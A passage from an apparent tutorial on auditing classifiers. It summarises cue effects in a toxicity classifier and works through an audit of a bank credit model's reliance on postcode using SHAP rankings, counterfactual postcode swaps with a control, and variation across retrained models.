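All ten cues affected how toxic the classifier rated online comments. An auditor would want to know that these cues included mentions of religion, race and sexual orientation. But the largest effect came from insults such as "idiot", which are a legitimate reason to call a comment toxic, so a person still has to decide which cues are spurious. The edits often removed several cues at once, so the measured effect of each cue can overstate its contribution.

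In a manual check of 100 rewritten texts, 94 kept their correct label. The method cannot find topics, writing styles or other patterns that are hard to express as a simple rule.

### An audit of a credit model

Suppose a bank's credit model has eight features, and an auditor wants to know whether it relies on postcode. The auditor picks a refused applicant, fixes 20 seeds and runs SHAP with 100 background rows per seed and all 256 coalitions of features. Each feature's average score has a standard error of 0.0045.

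| Feature | Runs in the top three | Average score for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Loan size | 20 of 20 | 0.120 |
| Savings | 17 of 20 | 0.080 |
| Postcode | 12 of 20 | 0.064 |
| Loan duration | 11 of 20 | 0.060 |

Postcode was outside the top three in 8 of the 20 runs, so a single run could have left it out. It is unclear whether postcode or loan duration ranks third, because the gap between their scores (0.004) is smaller than its standard error (about 0.006). But postcode's score is clearly above zero, which is reason enough to test it.

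The auditor then takes 400 past applications and submits each one twice, once with a postcode from area A and once with a postcode from area B, leaving everything else the same. To keep the applications realistic, the auditor uses only applicants whose other details are common in both areas. The model approves 260 applications with the first postcode and 228 with the second. Changing the postcode from A to B turns 36 approvals into refusals and 4 refusals into approvals.

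As a control, the auditor replaces the first postcode with another from area A. This turns 3 approvals into refusals and 2 refusals into approvals, so the model is responding mainly to the area. The test takes 1,200 predictions, compared with about 512,000 for the 20 SHAP runs. The test shows that the deployed model's decisions depend on postcode, whichever feature ranks third. Whether this amounts to discrimination depends on who lives in the two areas and whether the bank has a legitimate reason to treat them differently.

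If the bank plans to retrain every month, the auditor can train 20 more models with seeds fixed in advance and repeat the swap on each. Suppose moving applicants to area B lowers the approval rate by 5 percentage points on average, but by anything from 0 to 11 points in individual models. The deployed model, with an 8-point drop, is worse than average. A retrained one could be better or worse, so the bank would have to repeat the swap on each new model before using it.
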